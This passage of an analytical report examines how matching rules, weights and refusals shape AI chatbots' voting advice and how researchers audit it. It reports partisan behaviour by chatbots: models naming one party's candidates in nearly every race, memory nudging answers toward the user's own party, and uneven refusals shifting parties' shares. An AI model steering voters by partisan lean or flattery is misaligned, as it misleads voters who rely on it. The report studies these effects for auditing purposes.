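| Party B | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Party C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Party D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each of the four rules picks a different party:

| | Identical answers | City-block distance | Euclidean distance | Directional score |
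|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | **4** | 4 | √16 = 4.0 | −1 |
| Party B | 3 | **3** | √5 = 2.2 | 4 |
| Party C | 1 | 4 | √4 = **2.0** | 2 |
| Party D | 1 | 5 | √7 = 2.6 | **10** |

Party A wins the agreement count although it completely opposes the voter's strongest view. Party C scores well on Euclidean distance because it is never far from the voter, mostly because it is neutral on nearly everything. Party D is on the voter's side on every statement but goes further than the voter on four of the five. A hybrid rule that rescales the city-block and directional scores to run from −1 to 1 and averages them gives Party D 0.50 and Party B 0.45.

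The four rules rank the parties differently only because some answers are neutral or stronger than others. If everyone answers a plain yes or no and all statements have equal weight, every disagreement counts the same and all four rules produce the same ranking.

Some VAAs also place users and parties on a two-dimensional map, usually with an economic and a cultural axis, and measure the distance there. Averaging answers into two scores can hide disagreements. A voter who strongly supports one economic proposal and strongly opposes another averages 0, and so does a party that is neutral on both. They have the same economic position on the map, although their answers are 4 apart by city-block distance. Otjes and Louwerse (2014), in *Spatial models in voting advice applications*, found that makers of these maps justify their choice of dimensions only in very general terms. Maps also seem to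 suit politicians better than voters. In the Swiss data, Berdoz and colleagues found that three dimensions captured over half of the variation in candidates' answers but only about 30 per cent in voters' answers.

### What changed for real users

Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, recalculated the advice for real StemWijzer users from their answers. A majority would have received different advice if StemWijzer had used another spatial model (a way of representing the distance between voters and parties). How often each party came first also depended strongly on the method.

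StemWijzer has a short answer scale, and when most answers are "agree" or "disagree", the simple formulas give nearly the same results. Many of the switches therefore probably came from models that merge the statements into a few dimensions.

Smartvote has a longer answer scale, so the rules can differ more. Berdoz and colleagues applied seven rules to the answers of 485,838 people who used it before the 2023 Swiss election. For each user, they took as many top-ranked candidates as the user's canton had seats, then calculated each party's share of these recommendations. The table shows five of the rules. The last column gives the share of users whose top-ranked list of candidates came from the party they said they preferred.

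| | The Centre | Green Liberals | Social Democrats | Greens | Swiss People's Party | Preferred party came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 21.9% | 15.1% | 14.8% | 12.3% | 6.4% | 41.0% |
| City-block | 19.7% | 14.2% | 16.7% | 14.2% | 7.3% | 41.8% |
| Agreement count | 16.1% | 13.0% | 18.8% | 16.5% | 8.3% | 35.7% |
| Hybrid | 15.8% | 11.4% | 19.7% | 18.3% | 8.2% | 40.2% |
| City-block with bonus | 13.1% | 9.9% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 9.0% | 37.9% |

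The Centre gets about two-thirds more recommendations under the Euclidean rule than under the bonus rule, which Smartvote used until 2010. The bonus rule favours candidates who take firm positions. The Euclidean rule squares the gaps between answers, which helps moderate candidates because they are seldom very far from anyone. The other rules help both the left and the right-wing Swiss People's Party, so no rule simply favours the left or the right.

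A directional rule might partly explain why Gemini recommended the AfD in Germany about 50 per cent more often than the benchmark did, which used city-block distance. In Switzerland, switching from city-block distance to the bonus rule raises the Swiss People's Party's share by 23 per cent. The two countries' parties and voters differ, but the comparison suggests that a different rule could produce a sizeable part of such a surplus.

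Even VAAs that use the same rule have to decide how far apart the answers are. Nobody knows whether the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is as big as the step from "neutral" to "agree", but most VAAs treat them as equal. In *Hidden Distances*, Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026) varied the size of that step in the Kandidattest, a VAA that the Danish news outlet Altinget ran for the 2026 general election. Altinget keeps no user data, so the researchers invented voters by copying candidates' answers to the 29 questions and randomly changing some of them.

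Doubling the step changed the top party for 21.9 per cent of these voters, and halving it did so for 16.6 per cent. Both figures include cases where a second party only joined or left a tie for first place. A smaller step helped parties with strong positions, and the green party Alternativet gained up to 19.6 per cent more matches. Tripling the step gave the Social Democrats about 11 per cent more matches. Knudsen and colleagues estimate that such changes could move 4 to 13 of Denmark's 175 seats, but they call these figures loose upper bounds. The estimate counts every switch, including those that cancel each other out.

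### Importance weights

The effect of an importance rating depends on both its weight and the matching rule. Smartvote users could give a question a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2. The site's Euclidean formula multiplied each gap between answers by the weight before squaring it, so a top-rated issue counted 16 times as much as a low-rated one with the same gap. Under city-block distance, it would count four times as much. According to smartvote's *Voting recommendation*, the site used the Euclidean formula until 2025 and now uses city-block distance. If it kept the same weights, marking an issue as important now has a much weaker effect.

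When Berdoz and colleagues changed the available weights to 0.1, 1 and 10, left- and right-wing parties gained. Weights close to 1 favoured parties in the centre.

As Knudsen and colleagues describe Altinget's formula, a disagreement counts double if the user marks the question as important and triple if the candidate marks it too. Under this formula, a candidate who marks the same questions as the user can score lower than one who gives the same answers without marking any, but never higher.

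The Danish newspaper Politiken runs another VAA called Kandidattest, which Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026), in *It Takes So Little to Change So Much*, audited using its 2022 questions and 100,000 invented users per test. For each question, the tool looks up the number of points to add to a candidate's distance:

| | Same answer | Each further step apart |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 0 | 9 |
| Neutral | 6 | 6 |
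| Not important | 12 | 3 |

Every candidate starts with the points for giving the same answer, so those points don't affect the ranking. Only the steps affect it, so the table amounts to weights of 3, 2 and 1. But the starting points do affect the percentage on the screen. A user who marks all 20 questions as unimportant and agrees completely with a candidate sees a match of only 66 per cent.

Astante and colleagues found that adding 1 to every number in the points table changed the top party for 9 per cent of users, which they consider a serious lack of robustness. Rounding must be the cause, because the change adds exactly 20 points to every candidate's distance and so leaves their true order the same. The tool rounds each match to a whole percentage, which can create or break ties. Changing a single number by 1 altered the top party for at most about 10 per cent of users, so rounding may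 also explain much of the apparent sensitivity to weights. Politiken could fix this by ranking the candidates before rounding the percentages.

Removing a question had a larger effect. Removing one that the user had marked as important changed the top party for about 31 per cent of users, compared with about 12 per cent for an unimportant question. These users had answered at random, which leaves them roughly equally far from many parties, so real voters' results are probably more stable.

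### Neutral answers and blanks

A voter who answers "neutral" may have a considered middle position, know nothing about the issue, or reject the statement's wording. Distance rules treat all of these as a position halfway between the two sides and reward parties that are also neutral. Directional scoring multiplies the party's answer by zero, so the issue doesn't affect the score. "No opinion" shouldn't affect the score under any rule, and Smartvote ensures this by giving unanswered questions a weight of zero. A chatbot that converts "I'm not sure about nuclear power" into the middle of a scale assigns the voter a position they didn't express.

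Missing party positions are harder to handle. Suppose Party X answers all ten statements and its gaps with the voter add up to 10. Party Y answers only six, and its gaps add up to 9. Y wins if the checker adds up the gaps, because its four blanks add nothing to its total. X wins if the checker averages the gaps per answer, because its average is 1.0 and Y's is 1.5. X also wins if the checker counts blanks as neutral and the voter mildly agreed or disagreed with those four statements, because each blank then adds 1 to Y's total, bringing it to 13.

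Altinget avoids the problem by matching users only to candidates who answered every question, which excluded 24 of the 882 party candidates in the 2026 data. That is a small loss among hundreds of candidates, but the same rule applied to parties would exclude all of Reiwa in Japan, which left a single question blank. If the party's manifesto covers the issue, it is better to take the missing answer from there. Otherwise, the checker can try each possible answer and see whether the best match changes.

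### When one name is enough

People often ask for advice before they have given all their views. About 76 per cent of Smartvote users don't complete the questionnaire, and 34 per cent answer fewer than 30 of its 75 questions. *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate-Based Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate how likely these early recommendations are to stay the same as users answer more questions.

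The method first places the user on a two-dimensional map, using the user's answers so far and patterns in the candidates' answers. It then draws up to 1,000 plausible positions for the user, predicts the missing answers from each, and calculates the resulting recommendations. If the same candidates keep appearing, the current recommendation is fairly certain.

Bachmann and colleagues tested this on 1,122 Smartvote users from Zurich, who each receive 36 recommended candidates. The estimated certainty was off by 6.3 percentage points on average, compared with 10.2 for an ordinary progress bar. In a simpler version, they selected the candidates who ranked in the top 36 both on the answers so far and after the method predicted the rest. Only about half of the candidates selected after 15 answers were in the user's final 36, compared with about three-quarters of those selected after 35 answers.

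A chatbot that has been given three opinions has much less information than that. Choosing a party is easier than choosing candidates, because candidates from the same party tend to give similar answers, but three opinions will often be too few to single out one party.

The method could be adapted to decide when a chatbot may reasonably name only one party. If Party B comes first in 850 of 1,000 plausible sets of answers under city-block distance and in 800 under directional scoring, naming B alone is reasonable. If B comes first in only 300 under directional scoring, the chatbot should also name the rival and explain what the choice depends on. Any cut-off is a judgement. Bachmann and colleagues showed a candidate's name only above 70 per cent, the level that best separated correct previews from false ones.

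Testing more than one rule is essential because Bachmann and colleagues measured certainty only under city-block distance. A recommendation can be 95 per cent certain to stay the same after the remaining questions under one rule, yet change under another. The chatbot should use the predicted answers only to measure certainty. If they influenced which party it named, the voter would be getting advice based on opinions they had never given.

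Overstating certainty may also lead voters to stop answering questions sooner. In an experiment with Zurich residents, people who saw an artificially high certainty score stopped after 49 questions on average, while those who saw the unaltered estimate answered 63. The groups had only 17 and 22 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that a chatbot that confidently names one party after three sentences may discourage the voter from saying more.

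### Which rule is right?

One way to choose a matching rule is to find which best predicts how people vote. In *Matching voters with political parties and candidates*, Mendez (2012) compared four VAA models with competing algorithms. In *Modelling Proximity Versus Directional Logic in VAAs*, Mendez later set out to test the predictive accuracy of proximity and directional rules in different countries, using both full questionnaires and two-dimensional maps. Trechsel examined the algorithms of Wahl-O-Mat, Smartvote and EU Profiler and reported a preliminary finding that linear distances, such as city-block, did better than non-linear ones.

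This approach may do little to settle which rule to use. In the Swiss data, city-block, Euclidean and hybrid rules matched users with their preferred party 41.8, 41.0 and 40.2 per cent of the time, although they distributed recommendations very differently. The approach also treats voters' own choices as the standard, which has the problems described earlier. If voters don't all reason alike, a rule that predicts the average voter well could still be wrong for many of them.

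The choice of rule can also depend on what a voter wants a representative to do. Proximity scoring makes sense if the voter wants a party that shares their positions. Directional scoring makes more sense if they want a party that pulls policy their way, especially under coalition government. Suppose a voter is at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a coalition's policy falls halfway between its two members. If one member is at 4, adding a party at 7 produces a policy of 5.5, while adding a party at 10 produces the 7 that the voter wants. But this argument fails if other parties refuse to govern with the party at 10, as they do with the AfD.

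A voter may care most about avoiding serious disagreement with a candidate. Berdoz and colleagues measured disagreement between Swiss users and their recommended candidates on questions the users had marked as especially important. It was 7.8 per cent under the Euclidean rule, 11.0 per cent under city-block distance and 15.0 per cent under the agreement count. Part of the Euclidean rule's advantage probably comes from squaring the weights.

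The Euclidean rule is also the easiest of the three to exploit. If all of a party's candidates softened "yes" to "rather yes", the party's recommendations would rise by an average of 207 per cent under the Euclidean rule and 46 per cent under city-block distance, but fall by 36 per cent under the agreement count. Berdoz and colleagues therefore recommended that Smartvote replace the Euclidean rule, and suggested city-block distance as one option.

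The voter could also choose the rule. Most people could say whether they would prefer a party that is never far from their positions or one that pushes hard in their direction, even if they have no view on Euclidean distance. They could also name deal-breakers. Berdoz and colleagues suggest ranking candidates first by how few of these they violate, so that a strict user still gets a result. Letting the voter choose seems best for a chatbot, which can ask about these preferences in ordinary language. If the voter doesn't choose but has given positions on a scale, city-block distance is a sensible default because it is easy to explain and less open to manipulation than the Euclidean rule.

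The case for that default is weaker when voters describe their views in ordinary speech. Someone who tells a chatbot "I want less immigration" has given a direction but not a position on the scale. A distance rule needs a position, so the chatbot has to invent one. Directional scoring needs only the voter's side and some idea of how strongly they feel, so it is easier to justify here than in the German test, where voters gave exact numbers.

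### Judging a chatbot that states no rule

A chatbot that recommends a party without explaining its method has still weighed disagreements somehow. Similarly, Louwerse and Rosema point out in the conference version of *The Design Effects of Voting Advice Applications* that VAAs adopt a spatial model in practice even when they show no map. If nobody specified the matching rule beforehand, a checker can't call an answer wrong merely because the checker's preferred formula gives a different one.

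The checker should calculate the best party under each rule that suits the voter's question, and treat an answer as clearly wrong only if none of those rules picks it. Each rule needs a reason, as does each source of party positions, or too many parties will be defensible for the check to be useful. In the invented example, accepting all four rules would make all four parties defensible. The agreement count is hard to justify there because it ignores how strongly the voter feels and picks the party most opposed to the voter's main concern. Excluding that rule removes Party A from the defensible answers.

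The choice of rule also affects the Dutch test. An exact profile's own party always comes first under a proximity rule, but a more radical party can beat it under directional scoring. If a Kieskompas profile "agrees" with every statement and another party "completely agrees" with them all, that party scores twice as high as the profile's own party. The answer key therefore assumes proximity for profiles with five-point answers, but not for those with yes-or-no answers.

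A researcher can find out which rule a chatbot follows most closely by running the hidden-name test proposed for Gemini on voters for whom the rules disagree. If the chatbot usually picked parties like D, it would be behaving directionally, however it explained its choices. The second run, with the real names, would show whether it still followed the same rule. A chatbot that used proximity for left-wing voters and directional scoring for right-wing ones would favour the far right, even though some respectable rule would support each recommendation. Checking each recommendation separately would miss this, so the researcher also has to test whether the chatbot uses the same rule for everyone.

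## The United States in 2026, and what changes with more than two parties

In an American general election, the realistic choice is usually between a Democrat and a Republican. Researchers can therefore look for bias by judging which of the two an answer favours, without an expert survey or a matching rule. This test is useful, but it doesn't show whether a recommendation is warranted, and it works much less well in countries with more parties.

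### The Princeton audit

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports a test of ChatGPT in the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension put political questions to ChatGPT through each user's own account, twice with memory on, so that ChatGPT could draw on the user's earlier conversations, and twice with it off.

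Some questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration or local election news. Others were requests for voting advice. In one, a user who cared most about the cost of living asked whom to support for the Senate in Texas.

Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw a user's four answers to a question together, in random order, and didn't know which ones had used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts anyway, so the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation:

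**Memory effect = average gap in slant between memory-on and memory-off answers − average gap between two answers with the same setting**

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, Democratic or Republican, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. These figures are preliminary.

Some answers moved much further. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, since memory made no substantial difference to their sources or tone.

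Comparing answers with memory on and off is a good way to deal with biased judges. If a judge rates everything half a point too Republican, subtracting one rating from the other removes the error. But it also removes any lean that ChatGPT has both with and without memory. And if memory moves Democrats' answers to the left and Republicans' answers to the right by the same amount, the average across both groups doesn't change.

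The audit also can't show whether a recommendation fits the voter. The Texas voter named an issue but gave no position on it, so the proximity formula has a weight but no x and can't rule out either candidate. ChatGPT's memory may supply the missing position. An answer that moved towards the Democrat could be a better match if the user had often told ChatGPT that the government should cap rents, but it would be closer to flattery if ChatGPT had only guessed the user's party from their job. The judges would rate both answers the same.

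A researcher could separate these explanations by writing the voter's positions into the question. Memory would then add much less information, and any remaining movement towards the user's party would be harder to defend. *LLM Audit Miami*, a set of slides on AI voting advice, outlines an audit that comes closer to testing whether a recommendation fits the voter. It separately tests voters whose views align with a party, cross-pressured voters, and voters who disagree with both parties. For aligned voters, the right answer is known, as it is for the Dutch profiles. For voters who disagree with both parties, a matching rule will still pick the closer one, although the most useful reply may be that neither fits.

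### What happens when a chatbot must choose

Another American test gave a far more lopsided result. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 per cent.

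The question included nothing about the voter's views, so the models could not have matched the voter to a candidate. They weren't following local opinion either. GPT named the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok named the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. This is strong evidence that GPT leans Democratic and Grok leans Republican.

OpenAI replied that Convovo had used a developer interface and that the result doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. ChatGPT almost never named a candidate in the Princeton figures, which supports this. But a chatbot that seldom names a candidate may still lean towards one in what it emphasises. People also use other chatbots and can insist on an answer. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were recommending candidates before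 the midterms.

The German and Japanese experiments also required the models to name one party and used prompts that few voters would write. Their results may better describe how chatbots respond when forced to choose than how they respond in ordinary use. An audit of real accounts in those countries would show how often chatbots name a party to users at all.

### The tests that AI companies publish

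*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic tests whether its Claude models treat the two political sides alike. The test uses pairs of requests that differ only in their political side, such as a pair about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A grading model checks whether the two responses are equally helpful and well argued. It also records refusals and whether each response acknowledges opposing views. A model scores badly if it defends one side in three detailed paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points.

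The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3 per cent, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 per cent to 2.1 per cent. For both comparisons, the models were tested without Anthropic's standing instructions to be even-handed. Most of the improvement came from treating requests for political humour and for persuasion more equally.

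The grader is itself a Claude model. In the 2025 version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar test. The two models grade consistently, but they can make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

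OpenAI uses five versions of each question instead of two. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from strongly liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and strongly conservative points of view. A grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
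- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without a good reason

The resulting score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models scored up to 0.138, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the models' answers more than conservative ones did. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, still cites this test as its check on political bias.

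OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. The estimate covers recipes and computer code as well as answers about politics. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 10 per cent of the political ones. OpenAI accepts that the low rate partly reflects how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

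Neither company's test measures which party the model names when given a voter's positions. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still recommend the wrong one to voters. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent for even-handedness in Anthropic's 2025 comparison, and a later version chose Republicans 92 per cent of the time. The versions differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a high score for balanced essays doesn't guarantee balanced recommendations.

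Both tests also focus on American politics. OpenAI took many of its topics from US party platforms. It also left out answers that use web search, which voters are likely to need when they ask about candidates. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. That is plausible for faults such as dismissing the user, but it doesn't show how to measure balance among seven parties. Anthropic says it did not assess performance in international political contexts.

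### Parties that one scale can't separate

A left–right rating works for recommendations only if parties with the same score have similar positions. In this invented example, 0 is the most left-wing position and 10 the most right-wing, and distance is the sum of the gaps on the two issues.

| | Economy | Culture | Left–right average | Distance from voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 2 | 8 | 5 | |
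| Party P | 2 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Party Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Party R | 8 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

Party P agrees with the voter completely, and Party R is far from the voter on both issues. A judge who rated the recommendation on a single left–right scale would give all three parties the same score. Germany's Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW) resembles Party P, so an audit like Princeton's could find perfect balance even if a chatbot recommended a party like R to every voter who shared the BSW's views.

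Adding a second dimension helps. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) has models predict votes on real parliamentary proposals, then places the models and the parties on the same two-dimensional map, built from CHES, the European expert survey. The models came out left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against right-conservative parties. A map like this would separate P from R, but like the maps in VAAs, it could hide disagreements within each dimension. It also shows the models' own leanings rather than the advice they give.

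### More close calls and no natural opposites

Each additional party creates more close calls. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, and each party's position could be off by half a point in either direction. The boundary between two neighbouring parties could then be off by the same amount, which puts one-tenth of voters in an uncertain band one point wide. Six parties at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have five such bands between them, so for half of the voters, either of two parties would be a defensible recommendation.

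When parties are compared on several issues, almost any two can be close rivals for some voter, whereas on a single scale only neighbouring parties compete. The number of possible pairs rises from one with two parties to 21 with Germany's seven and 55 with Japan's eleven.

The choice of matching rule is also less of a problem with two parties if they take opposite positions. On a scale from −2 to 2, with x for the voter's answers and z for Party A's, Party B's answers are then −z, and

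**(distance to B)² − (distance to A)² = 4 × Σᵢ xᵢ × zᵢ**

The sum on the right is Party A's directional score, so Party A is closer by Euclidean distance exactly when directional scoring ranks it higher. Democrats and Republicans are fairly close to opposites on many issues, though not exact ones. Adding a more radical party on Party A's side breaks the equivalence.

Paired prompts have a similar difficulty. A request about Democratic healthcare policy pairs naturally with one about Republican healthcare policy. The BSW has no single counterpart, because its opposite would be the free-market FDP on taxes and the Greens on immigration. OpenAI's five points of view don't fit a BSW supporter either, because someone who wants better public services and less immigration is on the liberal side of one question and the conservative side of the other.

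A tester could compare every pair of parties, but with Germany's seven, Anthropic's 1,350 pairs would become 28,350. It would be simpler to make the same request once for each party, such as a persuasive essay on its tax policy, and compare the seven responses together. That would take 9,450 requests instead of the present 2,700. The grader would check whether any party's essay was clearly shorter or weaker than the rest, and the tester wouldn't have to decide which parties are opposites.

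### How much attention each party should get

When two parties are similar in size, dividing attention equally between them is close to dividing it by vote share. With more parties, these two standards can lead to opposite conclusions.

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) audited search engines and two chatbots before the 2024 European Parliament and American presidential elections. They counted how often answers to neutral questions mentioned each political family in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other family. To decide whether that was too much, they considered equal shares as a baseline, then compared the mentions with past election results, polls and media coverage.

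Researchers had to change the method for the United States. Answers to neutral questions there tended to mention both parties, which left little to measure, so they added questions about issues and checked whether the answers favoured Republican or Democratic concerns.

Equal shares are the weakest of these standards for voting advice. With seven German parties, each would get 14 per cent. An adviser that recommended the AfD to 20 per cent of voters would look biased in its favour, although the proximity rule gave about the same share for the German sample. Gemini's actual figure of 29 per cent would be 15 points too high under equal shares, compared with nine or ten under the proximity rule.

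The result also depends on whether parties or political families are treated equally. If three of eight parties belong to the radical right, that family gets 37.5 per cent of the mentions when the parties are treated equally, but 20 per cent when the five families are.

Past results are an unfair standard for new parties. The BSW didn't exist at the 2019 European election, so any mention of it in 2024 exceeds its previous vote share of zero, although it went on to win about 6 per cent. Polls would have been a better guide. But all of these standards concern visibility. That is reasonable for the general election questions Damião and colleagues applied them to, but not for recommendations to voters who have given their views.

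### Which parties lose from refusals

A chatbot's refusals can change each party's share of its recommendations, even though a refusal names no party. Suppose that among 100 voters, ten best match a party on the far left, ten match one on the far right, and 80 match two parties near the centre. The chatbot correctly matches every voter it answers, but refuses to answer half of those at each edge. Each edge party then gets five of the 90 recommendations, or under 6 per cent instead of 10. A comparison of left and right would still show perfect balance, because both edge parties lose the same number of recommendations.

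The Japanese experiment shows how hard refusals are to interpret. When voters gave no policy views, GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party 55 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66 per cent. They named the governing LDP in just under 5 per cent of cases. Miyazaki and Hall attribute these low shares to the refusals rather than a preference against the party.

Their figures don't fully support that. If refusals had reduced every party's share in proportion, excluding them would restore the original shares. But excluding refusals raises the LDP's share only to about 10 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 14 per cent for Gemini, far below the 41 to 50 per cent that the other three models gave it. Either the two models refused mostly when they would otherwise have named the LDP, or they were less inclined to name it in the first place. The LDP shares rest on only 10 to 15 answers each, so chance may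 also play a part. Repeating the refused requests with a firmer instruction to choose would help show which explanation is right.

Refusing to recommend a party to anyone would at least be consistent, and the Dutch data protection authority wants chatbots to do this. Refusal may still affect parties unevenly, because a voter who gets no answer has already heard of the LDP but may never have heard of the small party that fits them best.

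### New parties and late surveys

Every way of checking a recommendation needs party positions, and some parties form too late to have reliable ones. Japan's Centrist Reform Coalition formed weeks before the election of February 2026. It brought together politicians from the largest opposition party and Komeito, which had governed with the LDP until the previous October. A checker couldn't just average the two groups' records, because one had spent years voting against governments that included the other. According to Miyazaki and Hall, the prime minister called the election four days before a 13-day campaign, and the parties published their manifestos only days before the vote.

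Team Mirai, founded in 2025, also had almost no record in parliament. Miyazaki and Hall found that all five models under-recommended both Team Mirai and the far-right Sanseito relative to their election results. That comparison covers voters who gave no views, so it doesn't prove that anyone was recommended the wrong party. But it is what one would expect if models know little about newer parties.

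Expert surveys have gaps too. CHES does not cover Japan, and even in the countries it covers, a new party's scores can come late. The AfD was founded in February 2013 and contested that September's federal election, but CHES ran no round between 2010 and 2014. Anyone who wanted expert placements during that campaign would have needed another source for the AfD, the party voters knew least about.

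### Thresholds and coalitions

A vote for a party that perfectly matches the voter's views can still elect nobody. In Germany, a party normally needs 5 per cent of the vote to get seats in proportion to its support. In 2025, the BSW won nearly 2.5 million votes, or 4.98 per cent, and got no seats because it fell about 9,500 votes short.

That doesn't mean a chatbot should have steered voters away from the BSW. A vote for a party polling at 1 per cent will almost certainly be lost, but when a party is close to 5 per cent, a few thousand votes can decide whether it gets more than 30 seats or none, so its supporters have unusually good reason to turn out. The sensible advice is to name the best match and explain the risk that it will win no seats. If the chatbot silently replaces that party with a larger one, neither the voter nor a checker can tell whether it did so for policy or tactical reasons.

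Tactical choices also arise in the United States when more than two candidates run. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, in the mayoral primary and asked Claude for strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt lost. A proximity rule, which favors the candidate closest to the voter's views, would be the wrong test of this advice because she had asked how to stop a candidate.

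Coalitions also complicate the advice, because voters choose one party but often get a government of several. After Germany's 2025 election, the CDU/CSU formed a government with the centre-left SPD, so people who had voted CDU/CSU for lower taxes got a coalition partner with different priorities. If the BSW had won the votes it was missing to enter parliament, the CDU/CSU and SPD would have lacked a majority and would probably have needed the Greens as well. A vote for the BSW could therefore have helped bring the Greens into government, even though most BSW voters disagreed with them on immigration.

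In principle, a matching rule could account for this:

**Expected distance = Σ (chance of each coalition × its policy's distance from the voter)**

In practice, someone would have to estimate those chances before the election, given a vote for each party, and predict the policies the coalition partners would agree on. Those guesses would be far less reliable than the experts' placements. A chatbot would do better to match voters on policy and then report which partners each party has ruled out, since that information is usually public.

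### Why many parties can make checking easier

Despite these difficulties, multiparty countries often have better benchmarks than the United States. VAAs are well established in Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, so before each national election a checker can get the parties' answers to dozens of statements.

This also helps with new parties. Centrist Reform and Team Mirai answered the Yomiuri's questionnaire within weeks of Centrist Reform's founding. Their answers may be strategic or evasive, but starting from them is much better than waiting for an expert survey.

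Advice on American races is harder to check, because covering nearly 500 midterm contests means working out the positions of about 1,000 candidates, who don't all follow their party on every issue. Votes in Congress are a good source for sitting members, but a challenger who has never held office has no voting record. Party labels are enough to settle many cases, but they help much less in a primary, where the main rivals often belong to the same party.

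A correct answer is also more informative when there are more parties. In a two-party test with 100 voters, coin tosses would get 60 or more right about 3 per cent of the time. With 15 parties and equal numbers of voters for each, random guesses would get about seven right and would practically never reach 60. The errors can also show whether a chatbot favours large, radical or famous parties, which is hard to tell with only two choices. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of Swiss politics, argues that six major parties along a left–right axis give a finer measure than the two American ones, and make it easier to tell whether models really agree or the measurement is just noisy.

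The advantage is greatest in national elections with an established VAA. It largely disappears for the local parties in Dutch municipal elections, which no expert survey covers.
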